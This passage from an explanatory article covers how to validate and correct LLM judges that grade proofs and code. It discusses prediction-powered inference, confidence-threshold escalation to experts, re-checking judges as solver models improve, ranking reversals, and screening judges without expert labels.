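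The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than solving, and reference solutions can make judging easier. In Grayzel's study, Claude Opus 4.7 had a reference solution and passed about 17% of flawed proofs. The published figures imply that it failed about 8% of good ones. On that set r² is about 0.48, so 100 expert labels would be worth up to about 190. The comparison with QEDBench is rough because the proofs differ, but it suggests that better grading material also makes each expert label worth more.

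Prediction-powered inference needs labelled answers that are a random sample of the solver's work. Suppose the solver's true rate is 90%, but half of the labelled answers are flawed because the evaluator collected extra bad ones. If the judge's overall figure is 86% and it overestimates the rate on the labelled set by 14.5 points, subtracting that error gives an estimate of 71%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 90%, because it depends on l and h and not on how common flawed answers are. This is Lee and colleagues' main reason for preferring it. But it needs error rates that hold for the solver being evaluated, and Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption can fail badly. When experts can grade a fresh random sample for each solver, the prediction-powered estimate is safer.

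### Letting the judge grade only the cases it is sure of

Correcting an average doesn't change the individual verdicts. Selective judging tries to make those verdicts more reliable by using the judge only where it is confident. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a cheap model judges first and passes uncertain cases to stronger models. The method guarantees that the verdicts agree with humans at a rate the user chooses. It guaranteed over 80% agreement on a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached that level. It gave a verdict on almost 80% of the cases and used models as small as Mistral-7B for some of the judging.

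For hard tasks, the uncertain cases should go to experts, since stronger models may miss the same flaws. An evaluator who will accept at most 10% disagreement on the cases the judge keeps could set the system up like this:

1. Have experts and the judge grade the same random sample, and record a confidence score for each of the judge's verdicts.
2. Start with a very strict confidence threshold, count the disagreements above it, and calculate the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible given the size of the sample.
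3. Lower the threshold in steps for as long as that upper limit stays below 10%, and stop at the first failure. Stopping there prevents a lucky result at one of many thresholds from slipping through.
4. Use the last threshold that succeeded, and send every case below it to an expert.

Suppose one threshold keeps 200 of the sampled answers, with 10 disagreements. The observed rate is 5% and the upper limit, at 95% confidence, is about 8%, so the threshold is acceptable. The next threshold keeps 260 answers, with 20 disagreements. The observed rate of 7.7% is still below the maximum allowed, but the upper limit of about 11% is above it, so the procedure stops.

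A guarantee of this kind depends on new answers coming from the same population as the sample. A new solver, a new field of mathematics or a change to the prompt can invalidate it. The guarantee also covers only the average over all the cases left to the judge, so the judge may do much worse on one type of problem. The confidence score also has to help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Im's judge almost always repeated its verdict, right or wrong, so if repeatability were the measure of confidence, no threshold would work and experts would have to grade everything.

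A judge can also be too lenient and still meet the guarantee. If experts would pass 92 of every 100 answers that the judge keeps, a judge that passes all 100 disagrees with them only 8% of the time but misses every flawed answer. An evaluator who wants to catch flawed answers should therefore limit the error rate among passes alone, for example by requiring that at most 5% of the answers the judge confidently passes are flawed.

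Dorner and colleagues warn that dropping the cases the judge is uncertain about introduces a further bias. A solver whose bad answers tend to confuse the judge would have more of its failures dropped and rise in the ranking. Having experts grade those cases avoids this. If the judge grades 80% of a solver's answers and disagrees with experts on at most 10% of those, the solver's overall pass rate can be off by at most 8 percentage points.

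### Checking the judge again when models improve

Every method so far relies on expert labels for answers like the ones the judge is grading now, but new models write different answers. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) re-checked their judge for this reason, which researchers rarely do. They asked 11 models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In each field, past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. For example, help from social workers may have reduced the harm a child suffered, so a program trained on all the records will underestimate the risk of doing nothing. One accepted solution is to train only on the cases where nobody intervened.

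Claude Opus 4.8 used a detailed rubric to judge whether the code estimated the right quantity. In August 2026, one of the researchers graded 252 validation cases from six models by hand, and kappa was at least 0.8 for all 20 combinations of field, model and measure tested. In September, the researchers added five newer models, kept the same judge and rubric, and graded another 171 cases. The judge agreed with the researcher about whether the code was right on 104 of 105 responses in the main sample and on all 21 in an extra sample from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

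The new check was worth doing because the answers had changed in a way that could have misled a judge. When the prompt gave no hint about the problem, 17% of the older models' child-welfare responses mentioned it, compared with 80% of the newer models' responses. But only 23% of the newer responses had correct code, up from none. Another 57% described the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. If a judge gave credit for the explanation, the same judge would have been much more lenient in September than in August.

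The result of 104 out of 105 is more reassuring if many of the responses had faulty code. When the prompt explained the setting, the newer models' code was correct in 1,345 of 1,350 responses, so a judge that approved everything would agree with an expert on more than 99% of them.

An evaluator also needs more than a few flawed answers to show that a judge catches them. A judge that catches all of 3 flawed answers could still have a leniency rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If it catches all of 30, that upper limit falls to about 10%. A random sample from a solver that succeeds 95% of the time would need around 600 answers to include 30 flawed ones. Re-validation therefore requires checking more answers as models improve, unless the evaluator deliberately seeks out flawed answers and corrects for that when calculating averages.

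A judge can even reverse the ranking of solvers that are more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge without a reference grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and it is right on 80. Solver A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and solver B on the same 80 and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks a solver's answer correct only if the solver is also wrong. A is wrong on 15 of them and scores 95, while B is wrong on 5 and scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking is completely reversed whenever every solver is right on all the questions the judge gets right. In a more realistic test on MMLU, Llama 3 70B had 79% accuracy as a judge and still got the order of the top ten models badly wrong.

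### Screening judges without expert labels

Expert time is scarce, so it makes sense to discard unsuitable judges before the experts start. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose a procedure for this and try it on a model that coaches dental hygiene students. It has six stages:

1. Decide which qualities a judge can score with a rubric, and leave checks against known facts to ordinary software.
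2. Look for missing, impossible, duplicated or constant scores.
3. Compare judges that run on the institution's own computers with commercial ones. A local judge stays in if its agreement with the commercial judges isn't detectably different from their agreement with each other on most of the measures.
4. Test whether a judge favours its own model family or the model that supplied the training data.
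5. Check whether the choice between candidate coaches depends on which judge scores them.
6. Have experts grade answers without seeing the judges' scores, and keep a judge if its agreement with them isn't distinguishable from their agreement with each other.

Five judges scored versions of two small coaching models on seven measures, using 200 practice scenarios. Two of the three local judges passed the third stage on six of the seven measures, and no judge met the criterion for favouritism. One of the models, Granite-4.1-8B, led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and measure, but its lead wasn't clear enough on any measure to meet the researchers' rule for choosing it. Part of its lead came from the other model's answers being cut off, a fault that wasn't visible in the raw scores.

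The researchers have not carried out the sixth stage, and no dental expert wrote or checked the training data. They acknowledge that the first five stages can't validate a judge, because judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Passing the third stage is weak evidence even of similarity, since a real difference may not show up in a small sample.

One commercial judge flagged invented facts in answers where the other four judges found none, and the researchers treated this as a fault that their procedure had exposed. They may well be right, but among Jain and colleagues' judges, the minority that flagged a problem was often correct, which is why a veto worked better than a majority vote. Without an expert, nobody can tell whether the commercial judge raised false alarms or caught errors that the other four missed.

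*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that a panel doesn't count the same opinion several times. But highly correlated judges don't necessarily share mistakes, since two very accurate judges will also agree most of the time.

Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it has three parts: checking that a judge gives the same output the same score each time, comparing the judge with human experts using measures that correct for chance, and using several judges. The consistency check is an easy way to find an ambiguous rubric, but Im's very stable and very lenient judge would have passed it.

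In the second part, Google warns that a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the test answers are good. This effect gave the judge in the third section its 84% agreement. Lagonsin's report of the guidance gives no minimum score, but Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a separate page of Google documentation, advises aiming for a kappa of at least 0.61 between two labellers. On a validation set that is half good and half flawed, kappa equals 1 − h − l, the factor by which the judge shrinks differences between solvers. A judge with a kappa of 0.61 on such a set would make a 10-point improvement look like about 6 points.

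For the third part, Google suggests giving each criterion to a separate judge and running at least two different models on the same output. It says tracking how often they agree can reveal a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. This works if only one judge changes, but fails when both miss the same new kind of flaw. Judges often share errors, as Grayzel's three open models did.
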